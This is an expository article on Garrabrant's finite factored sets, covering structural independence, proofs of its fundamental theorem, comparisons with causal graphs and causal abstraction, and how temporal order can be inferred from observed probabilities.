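This is zero if U2 is fair or if U1 always lands the same way, but not in general. If two variables are independent under every factorizing distribution, the corresponding polynomials are zero for all probabilities, so every coefficient is zero. The proof must show that this happens only when the histories are disjoint.

Garrabrant's 2021 proof does this by breaking polynomials into irreducible divisors, much as whole numbers break into primes. He assigns each event a polynomial Q, the sum of one term for each point in the event. For example, the event that U1 is 1 has the polynomial p1(q0 + q1), and the event that the coins agree has p0q0 + p1q1. An event's polynomial breaks up exactly as the event itself splits into a product. The event that the coins agree can't be split into a product of one set of outcomes for each coin, so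 p0q0 + p1q1 is irreducible.

Each irreducible divisor of Q(z) belongs to a block of factors that one can't separate given Z = z. The rest of the proof shows that no block is in both histories:

1. Independence under every factorizing distribution gives Q(x,z) Q(y,z) = Q(x,y,z) Q(z). Every irreducible divisor of Q(z) therefore divides Q(x,z) Q(y,z), whatever x and y are.
2. Such a divisor must divide Q(x,z) for every x or Q(y,z) for every y. If it failed to divide Q(x,z) for some x and Q(y,z) for some y, it couldn't divide the product of those two polynomials.
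3. If it divides Q(x,z) for every x, then within the event the factors outside its block are enough to fix X. The block is therefore not in the history of X. In the same way, if it divides Q(y,z) for every y, the block is not in the history of Y.

#### A proof that changes one factor at a time

Garrabrant and colleagues give a different proof, which Matthias Mayer developed. It starts from relevance. A factor is relevant to an event A given C if changing only that factor's distribution can change the probability of A given C. For example, if U2 is fair, the probability that U2 is 1 given that the coins agree is p1, the bias of the first coin. The first coin is therefore relevant to the second given that they agree.

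The proof has three steps:

1. **One change can't shift two independent events.** Suppose that A and B are independent given C under every factorizing distribution. Take two such distributions that differ in only one factor, and average them. The average also factorizes. If A and B were both more likely under the same one of the two distributions, then under the average, A would be evidence for that distribution and so for B. If the change made A more likely and B less likely, A would be evidence against B. Either way they would be dependent. So the change can affect the probability of A or of B, but not both.
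2. **A factor relevant to A is irrelevant to B everywhere.** If some change to a factor affects A, then slightly different changes do too, so none of these affects B. One can move in a straight line from there to any other pair of distributions that differ only in that factor. Along the line, the effect on B is zero exactly when a certain polynomial is zero. That polynomial has infinitely many zeros, so it is zero along the whole line.
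3. **The relevant factors are exactly the history.** It is easy to see that factors outside the history are irrelevant. The difficult part is to show that every factor in the history is relevant. For this, Garrabrant and colleagues show that the relevant factors split C, by proving that they are independent of the irrelevant ones given C.

With these steps, the histories of A and B can't share a factor, because no factor is relevant to both. The result for variables follows from the result for events, since the history of a variable is the union of the histories of its values.

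The 2021 proof relies on the unique factorization of polynomials in many variables, and shows how each event breaks up into blocks. The 2024 proof needs little more than the fact that a nonzero polynomial in one variable has finitely many zeros. It also gives histories a probabilistic meaning, as the sets of factors whose distributions can make a difference. This seems to me a more useful way to think about histories than the definition, whose product condition can look arbitrary at first.

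Garrabrant and colleagues describe their theorem as a generalization of the corresponding theorem for d-separation. However, their proof that d-separation matches structural independence for the nodes of a graph uses the older theorem, so using this proof to derive the older theorem from the new one would be circular. They note that a direct proof of the match is possible, which would avoid the circularity.

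#### A small region of distributions is enough

To show that X and Y are structurally independent given Z, it is enough to show that they are independent given Z under every factorizing distribution in some open set, however small. We don't have to check all factorizing distributions. A set of factorizing distributions is open if, for each distribution in it, the set also contains every factorizing distribution close enough to that one.

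The proof again moves each factor's probabilities in a straight line, from a distribution in the open set to any other factorizing distribution. The difference between the two sides of the independence equation is a polynomial in the distance travelled, with degree at most twice the number of factors. This polynomial is zero along the first stretch of the line, which lies in the open set, so it is also zero at the end.

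The factorizing distributions form a square, with the bias of U1 along one side and the bias of U2 along the other. U1 and the XOR are independent only on the line where U2 is fair and on the two edges where U1 always lands the same way. These lines have zero area, so a pair of biases drawn at random from a continuous distribution would land on one of them with probability zero.

Such coincidences may still be common in practice. People make coins fair on purpose, and encryption relies on keys whose bits are as close to fair as possible. The theorem also doesn't measure how strong a dependence is. Two structurally dependent variables may share only 0.0003 bits of information, or none. The theorems about natural latents, by contrast, explicitly allow for errors measured in bits.

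### Rules for combining independence statements

Structural independence obeys the five rules in the table below, where "independent" means structurally independent and W is any variable whose value we already know.

| Rule | If | Then |
|---|---|---|
| Symmetry | X is independent of Y given W | Y is independent of X given W |
| Decomposition | X is independent of (Y, Z) given W | X is independent of Y given W |
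| Weak union | X is independent of (Y, Z) given W | X is independent of Z given (Y, W) |
| Contraction | X is independent of Y given W, and of Z given (Y, W) | X is independent of (Y, Z) given W |
| Composition | X is independent of Y given W, and of Z given W | X is independent of (Y, Z) given W |

Relations that obey the first four rules are semigraphoids, and those that also obey composition are compositional semigraphoids. d-separation obeys all five rules and a sixth, intersection. Structural independence doesn't obey intersection, a rule that causes problems when some variables are functions of others.

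Statistical independence obeys symmetry, decomposition, weak union and contraction under any single distribution. Garrabrant and colleagues use the fundamental theorem to show that structural independence obeys the same rules. If a rule's premises hold structurally, they hold statistically under every factorizing distribution. The rule's conclusion then holds under every such distribution too, so by the theorem it also holds structurally.

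Composition needs a separate argument because statistical independence doesn't satisfy it. Encryption gives a counterexample. Let X be a message in binary, Y a key of fair random bits as long as the message, and Z the encrypted text, which is the XOR of X and Y. Neither the key nor the encrypted text alone gives any information about the message, but together they reveal it, because the XOR of Y and Z is X.

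This isn't a counterexample for structural independence, because the "if" part of the rule is false. The encrypted text is a function of the message and the key, so its history overlaps with that of the message. The message and the encrypted text are probabilistically independent only if the key is fair, since a biased key would leak information.

In general, if the history of X shares no factor with the history of Y or the history of Z, then it shares none with their union, which is the history of (Y, Z). The same argument works for histories given any value of W. Although Y and Z together can reveal a third variable that neither reveals by itself, their joint history contains only factors that are already in one of their separate histories.

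Garrabrant's versions of these rules allow a variable to appear more than once, while the usual versions concern separate sets of variables. X is structurally independent of itself given Y exactly when X is a function of Y. If Y determines X, then X is constant given each value of Y, so its history is empty and has no overlap with itself. Wentworth and Lorell express the same fact with the graph X ← Y → X.

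### Beyond finite sets

The theory so far allows only finitely many points. This excludes many of the variables that natural latents are meant to describe, such as a temperature or the bias of a coin, which can take any value in a range. *A Theory of Structural Independence* (Mayer, 2024) extends the fundamental theorem to any family of independent background variables, including infinite families and variables that take continuous values.

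Without conditioning, the result keeps its simple form. X and Y are independent under all the relevant distributions exactly when one group of background variables determines X and a separate group determines Y. But several parts of the finite theory need changes.

**Single values can have probability zero.** In the finite theory, one works out the history of X separately for each value of Z. If Z is continuous, each exact value has probability zero, and conditional probabilities are unique only up to exceptions with total probability zero. One therefore has to choose the histories for all values of Z together. Mayer defines the conditional history as a function, called a random index set, that assigns a set of background variables to each point of the space. In the example where one coin decides who flips which of the others, the history of Alice's result is {2} at points where the deciding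 coin lands heads and {3} where it lands tails. X and Y are structurally independent given Z if their conditional histories are disjoint with probability 1.

**The distributions must agree on which events have probability zero.** Otherwise, it is unclear which exceptions can be ignored. Mayer fixes a reference distribution and compares it only with distributions under which the background variables are independent and the same events have probability zero. Also allowing distributions that give probability zero to further events does not change the result. The finite theory needs no such choice, because the uniform distribution gives every point a positive probability and so can always serve as the reference.

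**A smallest set may not exist in the old sense.** Consider an infinite sequence of coin flips, and let X be the long-run proportion of heads. Leaving out any finite number of flips doesn't change X, so no single flip belongs to every set of flips that determines X. The intersection of those sets is therefore empty, but the empty set doesn't determine X at every point. Ignoring exceptions of probability zero removes the difficulty. Kolmogorov proved that if the flips are independent, a quantity like X has a single value with probability 1. X is then effectively constant, so its history should be empty.

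**The product test fails in the infinite case.** For finite sets, one can check whether a group of factors splits an event by looking at which combinations of values occur in it. Mayer gives a counterexample to the corresponding test in the infinite case. Even if every smallest piece of information about Z corresponds to a product-shaped set, the background variables may not separate as the theorem requires. The definition of history therefore has to use conditional independence directly instead of relying on the shape of the events.

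## Small-scale and large-scale variables in one model

A physicist who models the molecules of a gas may also want a variable for its temperature. The molecules' velocities already determine the temperature, but the extra variable makes the model usable, because a thermometer responds to an average and nobody could predict its reading from a list of 10^16 velocities. People also reason between the parts of an object and the whole, as when they infer a loose joint from a table's wobble or expect a table with a loose joint to wobble. A model that supports both inferences needs variables for the parts and for the whole, and some of these will be functions of others.

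Exact functions are more common in models of the world than in the world itself. Garrabrant gave the example of two calculators in his conversation with Filan. Neither calculator physically determines what the other does, but in a high-level model the answer on one determines the answer on the other.

### A vector, its mean and a noisy measurement

Garrabrant and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with three variables. X is a vector of numbers, such as the velocities of some particles. Y is their mean, and Z is Y plus independent noise, like the reading of an imperfect instrument.

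Here is a small version. Two particles each have a velocity of 0 or 1, with equal chances, so their mean is 0, ½ or 1. The instrument adds an error of 0 or ½, also with equal chances. Two conditional independences hold:

- **Z is independent of X given Y.** The instrument responds only to the mean, so someone who knows the mean learns nothing more about the reading from the separate velocities.
- **Z is independent of Y given X.** Someone who knows both velocities can calculate the mean, so the mean is no news to them.

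But Z is not independent of X and Y taken together. It shares 0.81 bits of information with them.

This contradicts the intersection axiom, which says that if Z is independent of X given Y, and of Y given X, then Z is independent of the pair (X, Y). The axiom fails when X and Y contain the same information about Z, as the velocities and their mean do here, because each then adds nothing to the other even though both are informative. According to *Causal Networks* (Verma and Pearl, 2013; first published in 1988), the axiom holds whenever every combination of values has a positive probability. In the example, many combinations are impossible, such as two velocities of 0 with a mean of 1.

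### Why no causal graph fits

A graph is an I-map, or independence map, of a distribution if every independence that d-separation finds in the graph also holds in the distribution. It is a perfect map if it also misses none. No graph with the nodes X, Y and Z is a perfect map of the example:

1. If an arrow joins two nodes, no set of other nodes d-separates them. Z is independent of X given Y, so a perfect map can't have an arrow between Z and X.
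2. Z is also independent of Y given X, so there can't be an arrow between Z and Y.
3. Z is then unconnected to the other nodes, so the graph implies that Z is independent of both, which is false.

Each graph in the table therefore gets something wrong.

| Graph | Z independent of X given Y | Z independent of Y given X | False independences |
|---|---|---|---|
| X → Y → Z | Shown | Missed | None |
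| Y ← X → Z | Missed | Shown | None |
| X → Y, with Z unconnected | Shown | Shown | Z from X and Y |

Adding hidden nodes doesn't help, because d-separation obeys the intersection axiom in graphs of any size.

The same problem affects natural latents. If X and Y are observables and Z is a latent, the two independences are exactly the redundancy conditions of the stochastic definition. An exact natural latent that carries any information about its observables therefore violates the intersection axiom, and no graph can be a perfect map of the latent and its observables.

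Algorithms that infer graphs from data can make serious errors in such cases. The PC algorithm, a standard method, starts by linking every pair of variables and deletes a link if the pair tests as independent given some of the others. *Causal discovery for time series from multiple datasets with latent contexts* (2023) works through a chain like this one, in which Y is a function of X, and finds that the algorithm deletes both of Z's links. The resulting graph, the last in the table, leaves Z unconnected to its cause.

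A little noise in Y removes the contradiction but not the practical problem. Suppose X is a fair bit, Y is a copy of X that is wrong once in 1,000 times, and Z is a copy of Y that is wrong 10% of the time. Every combination of values is now possible, and X → Y → Z is a perfect map. But Y and Z share only 0.0025 bits of information given X, compared with 0.53 bits if we don't know X. We can tell that Z depends directly on Y only from the rare cases in which X and Y disagree. Relationships this close are likely in climate data, according to *Causal discovery on vector-valued variables and consistency-guided aggregation* (2025), because neighbouring points on a grid have almost the same values. Treating the whole field as a single node avoids this problem, but the graph then has no separate node for an average over the field.

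### Marking which variables are functions

Another remedy is to keep the graph X → Y → Z and mark Y as a function of its parent. *Causal Networks* describes a rule for such graphs, under which a path is also blocked if the known variables fix the value of a node on it. *Bayes-Ball* (2013) calls a marked node "effectively observed" if each of its parents is either known or itself fixed by the known variables. Mooij (2026), in *Causal Reasoning with Bipartite Graphical Causal Models*, proves that a version of the rule called D-separation is equivalent to adding every such node to the known variables and then applying ordinary d-separation.

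This is enough for the example. If we know X, we also know Y, so Y adds no information about Z. Knowing only Y blocks the path from X to Z in the usual way. The impossibility result therefore applies only to graphs without such marks.

But the rule follows the arrows in only one direction. Suppose a second instrument gives a noisy reading, W, of the second particle's velocity, X2. The graph is X1 → Y ← X2 → W, with Y marked as the mean of X1 and X2. X1 and Y together determine X2, so W and X2 are independent given X1 and Y. D-separation does not detect this independence, because X2 has no parents and the rule counts it as fixed only if we observe it directly.

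Garrabrant acknowledged to Filan that some of Pearl's work allows deterministic variables, but said that this work is much worse at inferring causal structure from data.

### The same variables in a factored space

A factored space represents the two particles and their instrument without any special marks. It has three factors: the first velocity (1), the second velocity (2) and the instrument's error (3). As before, a variable's history is the smallest set of factors that determines it. When we condition on an event, the history must also satisfy the product condition.

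| What we know | History of X | History of Y | History of Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | {1, 2} | {1, 2} | {1, 2, 3} |
| Y is 0 or 1 (and which) | Empty | Empty | {3} |
| Y is ½ | {1, 2} | Empty | {3} |
| X | Empty | Empty | {3} |

The histories of X and Z are disjoint given any value of Y, and the histories of Y and Z are disjoint given any value of X. Without conditioning, the history of Z overlaps with those of both X and Y. The space therefore represents the two conditional independences without implying that Z is independent of the pair (X, Y).

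It also handles the second instrument. Given X1 and Y, X2 has only one possible value, so its history is empty and can't overlap with W's.

Factored spaces lack perfect maps for some distributions too. For example, take two fair coins and their XOR, any two of which are independent. If a factored space represented all three independences, the composition rule would make the XOR independent of the pair of coins, but the pair determines the XOR. Ordinary graphs fail for the same reason, since d-separation also obeys composition.

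### Turning a Bayes net into a factored space

Factors have to be independent, so if X influences Y, the two can't both be factors. Garrabrant and colleagues therefore give each node one factor for every combination of values its parents can have.

Consider the graph X → Y, where X is whether it rains and Y is whether the street is wet. The probability of rain is 0.3. The street is wet with probability 0.9 if it rains and 0.1 if it doesn't. The graph gives three binary factors:

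- A is whether it rains.
- B0 is whether the street would be wet without rain.
- B1 is whether the street would be wet with rain.

X is equal to A. Y is equal to B0 if A is 0 and to B1 if A is 1. The factored space has eight worlds:

| A | B0 | B1 | X | Y | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.063 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.567 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.007 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.063 |
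| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.027 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.243 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.003 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.027 |

Each pair of values of X and Y occurs in two worlds, which differ only in what would have happened if the weather had been different. Adding the probabilities of these two worlds gives the same probability for the pair as the graph does. For example, the probability of rain and a wet street is 0.243 + 0.027 = 0.27, which equals 0.3 × 0.9.

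The history of X is {A}. The history of Y is {A, B0, B1}, because changing any one of these factors changes Y in some world. So X is strictly before Y, as the arrow suggests. If we learn that it rained, the history of Y shrinks to {B1}.

The construction makes B0 and B1 independent, which no observation of X and Y can confirm. We could instead use a single factor for the street, with the values "always dry" (probability 0.1), "wet only if it rains" (0.8) and "always wet" (0.1). The probabilities of X and Y would be the same. But if it rained and the street is wet, the chance that it would have been wet without rain is 0.1 in the eight-world space and 0.11 with the single factor.

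The construction preserves d-separation and ancestry among the nodes of any Bayes net, so factored spaces can represent every pattern of independence that d-separation can. They can also represent some patterns that d-separation can't, as the particle example shows, and in this sense they are strictly more expressive.

The drawback is that the factored space can be very large. A binary node with ten binary parents needs 1,024 factors, so the space has at least 2^1024 worlds. By contrast, an algorithm in *d-Separation* (Geiger, Verma and Pearl, 2013) finds every node that is d-separated from a given one in time proportional to the number of arrows. The factored space is useful for defining independence, but listing its worlds is impractical.

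### One space or a separate model for each level

Causal abstraction keeps the levels separate by using one causal model for the small-scale variables, another for the large-scale ones, and a map between them. Recent work on causal abstraction mostly builds on Pearl's structural causal models, in which each variable is a function of its direct causes and some noise. Factored spaces seem to have had little influence on this work so far.

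The central requirement concerns interventions, which set a variable from outside instead of only observing it. According to *Unsupervised Causal Abstractions Discovery* (2026), intervening in the low-level model and then translating the outcome to the high level should give the same result as translating the intervention first and then applying it to the high-level model.

The two routes agree for the particles. Setting their velocities to 0 and 1 has the same effect on the instrument as setting them to 1 and 0, and both correspond to setting the mean to ½. But suppose the instrument instead measures only the first particle and gives the wrong velocity 10% of the time. It reads 1 with probability 0.9 if the velocities are 1 and 0, and 0.1 if they are 0 and 1, so no single prediction for "set the mean to ½" is right in both cases.

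*Causal Abstraction Inference under Lossy Representations* (2025) treats a high-level intervention as a probability distribution over the low-level interventions that could produce it. If both low-level interventions are equally likely, the prediction is 0.5, which is wrong by 0.4 either way. *Multi-Level Causal Embeddings* (2026) measures error by the largest such gap between the two routes. The theory of factored spaces has no comparable measure. Having one is an advantage because maps between levels are usually only approximately correct in practice, as *Abstracting Causal Models* (2018) points out. Another advantage is being able to choose the level that suits the question or the available data.

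Neither model contains both the velocities and their mean, so neither can represent that the reading is independent of the velocities given the mean. Separate models are also awkward when a rough description of an event influences the event itself. Garrabrant complains that when a graph contains both an agent and a coarser version of the agent, it is unclear which should have the outgoing arrow.

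For example, suppose someone decides whether to take an umbrella after hearing a perfectly reliable forecast of rain. A graph with one node for the day's events needs an arrow from that node to the decision and another back. A factored space can use three factors: whether it rains (1), whether the person heeds forecasts (2) and how windy it is (3). The forecast's history is {1}, the decision's is {1, 2}, and the history of a full record of the day, including how wet the person gets, is {1, 2, 3}. The forecast is a function of the full record and still comes before the decision, so there is no loop. If the forecast can be wrong, it is no longer a function of what happens, and this order isn't guaranteed.

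#### What it means to set a large-scale variable

Garrabrant told Filan that a factored set can serve as a theory of intervention, because one can change one coordinate of a point and leave the others alone. But Garrabrant and colleagues don't define an operation for setting an arbitrary variable. In a factored set converted from a Bayes net, one can set a node's variable by fixing all of the node's own factors. For example, setting B0 and B1 to 1 makes the street wet and leaves the rain unchanged, as in Pearl's theory. The mean of two velocities, however, has no factors of its own, and one can set it to ½ in two different ways.

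Mooij shows that this kind of ambiguity also occurs in ordinary physical systems. Water flows into a bathtub at a constant rate and leaves through the drain until the two flows balance. The outflow depends on the pressure at the drain, and the pressure depends on the water's depth. Suppose that, in convenient units, the inflow is 2 and the depth and pressure both settle at 4. There are at least three ways to set the depth to 1:

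| Method | Outflow | Pressure |
|---|---|---|
| Cut the tub down so that it overflows at that height | 1 | 1 |
| Disable the drain and send the inflow straight to the outflow | 2 | 1 |
| Seal the tub at that height and keep it full | 2 | 4 |

Each method replaces a different one of the three equations that describe the tub. Mooij therefore requires specifying both the equation an intervention replaces and the variable it sets. To set the mean velocity in a factored space, one would likewise have to say which factors to change and how.

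## Inferring which variable comes first from probabilities

The examples so far started from a factored space and read an order off it. Someone who has only a table of observed probabilities must work backward from the table. Many factored spaces could produce the same table, and they can imply different orders. Garrabrant accepts an order only if all of these spaces imply it.

### The procedure

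Garrabrant starts from a finite set of possible observations and counts every way of sorting them into groups as a variable. The method has four steps:

1. Estimate the probability of each observation.
2. List which variables are independent of each other and which are dependent, including cases where one already knows a third variable. The list doesn't have to be complete.
3. Consider every factored space model that matches the list. Variables listed as independent must be structurally independent in the model, and variables listed as dependent must not be.
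4. Conclude that X comes before Y only if, in every one of these models, the history of Y contains the history of X and at least one other factor.

Adding a fact to the list can rule out models but can't bring any back, so new facts never overturn an earlier conclusion. But if the facts contradict each other, no model matches the list and every possible order trivially passes step 4, so one must also check that at least one model exists.

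Garrabrant allows models with distinctions that nobody observes, as well as factorizations of the observations themselves. The example of rain and a wet street shows why. It has four possible observations, whose distribution is set by three separate probabilities: the chance of rain, the chance of a wet street with rain, and the chance of a wet street without it. Two binary factors allow only two adjustable probabilities, so in general only the factorization with a single factor would fit. In that factorization, all variables except constants have the same history, so none is strictly before another. Considering only factorizations of the observations would be simpler, but we would miss the eight-world model in which rain comes before the wet street, and its mirror image, in which the wet street comes first. If we consider both, the method correctly leaves the order open.

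There are then infinitely many candidates, since one can always add a factor that no observation reveals. Establishing an order requires a proof that covers all of them.

### Two bits and their XOR

Wache's *Finite factored sets in pictures* works through an example where such a proof is short. An experiment produces two bits, X and Y, and Z is their XOR. The table gives the probability of each pair, with the value of Z in brackets.

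| | Y = 0 | Y = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| **X = 0** | 1% (Z = 0) | 9% (Z = 1) |
| **X = 1** | 81% (Z = 1) | 9% (Z = 0) |

X and Y are dependent, because X is 0 in about 1% of the cases where Y is 0 and in half of the cases where Y is 1. But X and Z are independent, because Z is 0 with probability 10% whichever value X has.

From this independence it follows that X comes before Y:

1. X and Z are independent, so their histories have no factor in common.
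2. Y and Z together fix X, so every factor in the history of X is in the history of Y or of Z. None of them is in the history of Z, so all of them are in the history of Y.
3. X and Y together fix Z, so by the same reasoning the history of Y contains the whole history of Z.
4. Z isn't constant, so its history contains at least one factor. That factor is in the history of Y but not in the history of X, so X is strictly before Y.

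At least one model matches these facts. Its two factors are X and Z, and the history of Y contains both. Z is also strictly before Y, while neither X nor Z is before the other.

Intuitively, the table is simpler to generate with X first. Given X, one can produce Y by flipping X with a fixed probability of 90%. Given Y, the probability of a flip is not fixed, because X differs from Y 99% of the time if Y is 0 and 50% of the time if Y is 1. Garrabrant and colleagues cite earlier work that also infers causal direction from the independence of functions of variables, but only for two binary variables.

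### What a causal graph leaves open

If X and Y are the only candidate variables, Pearl's method can establish that they are dependent but not which comes first.

We can add Z to the graph by hand. X and Z are independent, but each is statistically dependent on Y. This is the pattern of a collider, so Y can't be a cause of X. Hidden common causes remain possible, but Wache argues that they make no real difference here. If a hidden variable caused both Z and Y, then Z would be independent of X and Y once we knew the hidden variable. Since X and Y together determine Z, the hidden variable would have to determine it too. The same argument applies to a hidden cause of X and Y.

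So the extra conclusion comes mainly from considering Z at all. However, according to MIRI's *Finite Factored Sets* (2021), the transcript of a talk by Garrabrant, Pearl's method can sometimes infer an order that factored sets can't, because it assumes more about what the variables are.

### A chain of three bits

Garrabrant's other example adds a third bit, W, which could be a noisy reading of Y. The list contains these facts:

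- X is independent of Z, the XOR of X and Y.
- Given Y, W is independent of X and of Z.
- If we don't know Y, W depends on X and on Z.
- Y doesn't fix W.

It follows that X is before Y and Y is before W. The first half of the proof is the same as for two bits, and shows that the history of Y consists of the histories of X and Z. The second half uses conditional histories:

1. Once we know Y, X and Z fix each other. This ties together all the factors in the history of Y, so the history of X given the value of Y contains every one of them.
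2. W is independent of X given Y, so the history of W given the value of Y contains none of these factors. They can affect W only by changing Y.
3. W does depend on X, so changing Y must change W in some worlds. Any factor that can change Y can therefore change W, and the history of W contains the whole history of Y.
4. Y doesn't fix W, so the history of W contains at least one further factor.

This extends the method from a single pair to a chain. A graph with only X, Y and W would again not determine the direction, because the independence of X and W given Y fits a chain from X to W, a chain from W to X, and a fork with Y as the common cause.

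Garrabrant shows that the list is consistent by giving a model with twelve worlds for the eight observations. Its factors are X, Z and a switch with three settings, which sets W to 0, sets it to 1 or makes it copy Y. A world in which the switch sets W to 1 can produce the same observation as one in which W copies a 1. A reader of the online series *Finite Factored Sets* proposed a model with eight worlds, in which the third factor is whether W matches Y.

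Both models match the list, but the twelve-world model can reproduce some probabilities that the smaller one can't. In the smaller model, W must have the same error rate for both values of Y. Suppose Y is whether a machine has a fault, and W is an alarm that misses 5% of faults and sounds in 1% of cases without a fault. The twelve-world model can reproduce this if the switch is set to 0 with probability 5%, to 1 with probability 1% and to "copy" with probability 94%. No factorization of the eight observations can match both the list and these error rates.

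### When an independence is a coincidence

A reader of Wache's post wrote a short program that chose Y first and still produced the two-bit table. The program set Y to 1 with probability 18%, then set X to 1 with probability 1/2 if Y was 1 and 81/82 if Y was 0.

Wache replied that this works only for exactly the right probabilities. If we change 81/82 to 80/82, for example, Z is 0 in 18% of the cases where X is 0 and 10% of the cases where X is 1, so X and Z are no longer independent. If X comes first and an independent process decides whether to reverse it, X and Z are independent whatever the probabilities. The method assumes that probabilities in nature aren't tuned to make variables independent, as they were in the program. Pearl's method relies on a similar assumption, called faithfulness.

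Another reader doubted that this assumption is reasonable for a variable such as Z, which someone constructed for a purpose. The standard results that justify faithfulness cover cases like linear models with randomly drawn coefficients. In factored spaces, randomly drawn probabilities produce such coincidences with probability zero. This earlier result partly answers the objection because it covers every variable, including constructed ones, but real probabilities may not resemble random draws.

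The sealed box is a case where they don't. Its two results differ with probability 0.18, whatever the first result is. The first result is therefore independent of their XOR, which suggests that it comes before the second. But the second result is also independent of the XOR, which suggests the reverse order. No model matches both independences, because by the composition rule the XOR would then be structurally independent of the pair of results that determines it.

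The problem is that each result is heads exactly half the time. Suppose instead that Bob's memory cell holds heads with probability 0.6. The results still differ 18% of the time whether the first is heads or tails, but they now differ 13% of the time if the second is heads and 25% if it is tails. The method then puts the first result before the second, as Bob's model does. Alice's model could no longer match the probabilities, because it gives heads-tails and tails-heads the same probability however often the box picks each coin.

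A binary variable can also be true with probability exactly 1/2 because of how it is defined. One reader of the talk gave the example of whether a person is above the median height and whether they are above the median age. Each of these variables is independent of the XOR of the two, however strongly height depends on age.

Garrabrant told Filan that neither his framework nor Pearl's treats rational probabilities as something that just happens. But someone who knows nothing about four possibilities will often give each a probability of one quarter, and this creates independences that no factored space explains. Filan added that a computer can output only a limited class of numbers, so a theory that sets aside special values may set aside every probability the computer could assign. Garrabrant tentatively suggested adding symmetries to a factored space, such as a rule that exchanging two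 bits leaves the probabilities unchanged. He didn't expect the fundamental theorem to carry over directly, and he didn't know how inference would work in such a space.

### What a finite sample can show

Even if the true probabilities contain no coincidences, a finite sample can't establish that two variables are exactly independent. In the two-bit example, we would compare how often Z is 0 when X is 0 and when X is 1. With N trials, the standard error of the difference is about 1/√N, or about 3 percentage points for 1,000 trials and 1 point for 10,000. A true difference of half a point would usually go unnoticed even with 10,000 trials.

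Such a mistake matters because the proof relies on exact independence. If X and Z are slightly dependent, the proof gives no reason to think that X is before Y, or even that this is nearly true. The theorems about natural latents, by contrast, allow for small errors.

A Bayesian comparison would make the evidence more gradual. One of Wache's readers similarly suggested preferring structures that didn't give the observed independence a prior probability of zero. For example, we could compare a model in which X comes first, with two unknown probabilities, to a model in which Y comes first, with three. If all values of these probabilities are equally likely beforehand, 10,000 trials that match the table exactly favour the first model by about 65 to 1, and a million trials favour it by about 650 to 1. This evidence is useful but grows slowly, and a slight real dependence would eventually reverse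 it.

In a conversation with Garrabrant, Filan asked how he could apply the method to his own life, which happens only once. Garrabrant accepted that the method makes most sense for an experiment that one can repeat a huge number of times, and said that Pearl's approach has the same limitation.

### When no independence is left to find

The method also needs observations that don't mix all the factors together. Garrabrant notes that if there are far fewer observations than worlds, and the map from worlds to observations is random, the only independences will probably be trivial ones.

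Suppose a space has ten binary factors, and so 1,024 worlds, each of which leads to one of 16 observations chosen at random. Take a variable that sorts the 16 observations into two groups of eight. For the variable not to depend on a particular factor, any two worlds that differ only in that factor must fall in the same group as each other. There are 512 such pairs of worlds, so the probability of this is 2^−512. Almost every variable therefore has all ten factors in its history, and no two such variables are structurally independent.

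Unlike random maps, real instruments may keep some factors separate in their readings. A thermometer and a microphone in the same room, for example, respond to largely different things. But in raw data such as the pixels of a photograph, nearly every simple variable could depend on nearly every factor.

Garrabrant suggests that the probabilities might still reveal some structure. In the example, ten numbers determine the distribution over the 16 observations, while specifying an arbitrary distribution over them takes 15. Most distributions therefore couldn't have come from ten binary factors, whatever the map from factors to observations. He proposes this as a research direction but gives no procedure.

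He also considers observations that pass through a filter, so that some worlds never appear in the data. Allowing for filters would add candidate models, so fewer conclusions would hold in all of them.

### Searching for models and proofs

The number of variables grows very quickly with the number of bits. Two bits have 15 variables, counting the constant, and three bits have 4,140. Those form more than 8 million pairs, and testing for independence given a third variable adds many more cases. The number of models is also a problem. There are about 69 billion ways to map twelve worlds to eight observations, although many differ only in labels, and the true model may need more than twelve worlds.

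In 2021, Garrabrant didn't know whether any algorithm could always decide if a given order follows from a given list. Checking models one by one can show that an order doesn't follow, because one counterexample is enough. Showing that it does follow this way would require a limit on the size of the models to check, which he didn't have. The alternative is to search for proofs like the one for two bits, which combine simple facts about which histories overlap and which contain others. He didn't know whether such a search could be efficient.

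Garrabrant told Filan that he had only a couple of proofs of concept and would like someone else to write a program that searches for proofs. His later paper with colleagues lists a modelling framework, a criterion for independence and a theorem about it as its contributions, but no inference algorithm.

One of Wache's readers asked whether finding the right factorization is easier than guessing Z directly. Wache answered that her intuition favoured factored sets, because graphs become unwieldy when some variables are functions of others, but she said she didn't know of a formal procedure. For two bits, the reader's doubt seems justified, because anyone who thinks of testing the XOR can find the independence. Factored sets give a reason to test the XOR and show what follows if the test succeeds.

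### Is this order really time?

The MIRI transcript compares a variable's history to the past light cone in physics, which contains everything that could have influenced an event. A later event's past light cone contains the past light cones of the events that led up to it.

The comparison works well for the Game of Life, a grid of cells that live or die at each step depending on their neighbours. If the factors are the cells of the starting grid, a cell's state after one step depends on a square of 9 of them, and its state after two steps depends on a larger square of 25 that contains those 9. Each state of the cell is therefore strictly before the next.

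A reader of the talk gave an example where the relation "before" matches the order of events less well. Alice knows the numbers in three sealed envelopes, and Bob knows the numbers in ten, including Alice's three. What Alice knows is strictly before what Bob knows, whether Alice opens her envelopes first and tells Bob the numbers or Bob opens all ten and tells Alice her three. The reader concluded that the relation has less to do with causes than with depending on fewer basic facts. Garrabrant wrote in the same discussion that he endorsed a view of this kind, at least locally, and that it pointed to the largest difference between his theory of time and Pearl's.

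When he explained this difference to Filan, he returned to his scepticism about variables. He argued that if X′ is an exact copy of X, it makes no sense to ask which of the two Y responds to. Alice's knowledge and the contents of her three envelopes carry the same information, so they must have the same place in the order, even if she learned the numbers last.

Newcomb's problem, a thought experiment from decision theory, shows even more clearly how this order differs from clock time. A person can take either a closed box alone or both that box and a second one containing $1,000. A perfect predictor has already put a large sum in the closed box if it foresaw that the person would take only that box. The prediction happens before the choice in clock time, but the two always agree, so Garrabrant places them at a single point in what he calls logical time.

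Garrabrant and colleagues say the word "time" is justified because one can define the order using structural independence alone, but they consider the philosophical argument outside their paper's scope.

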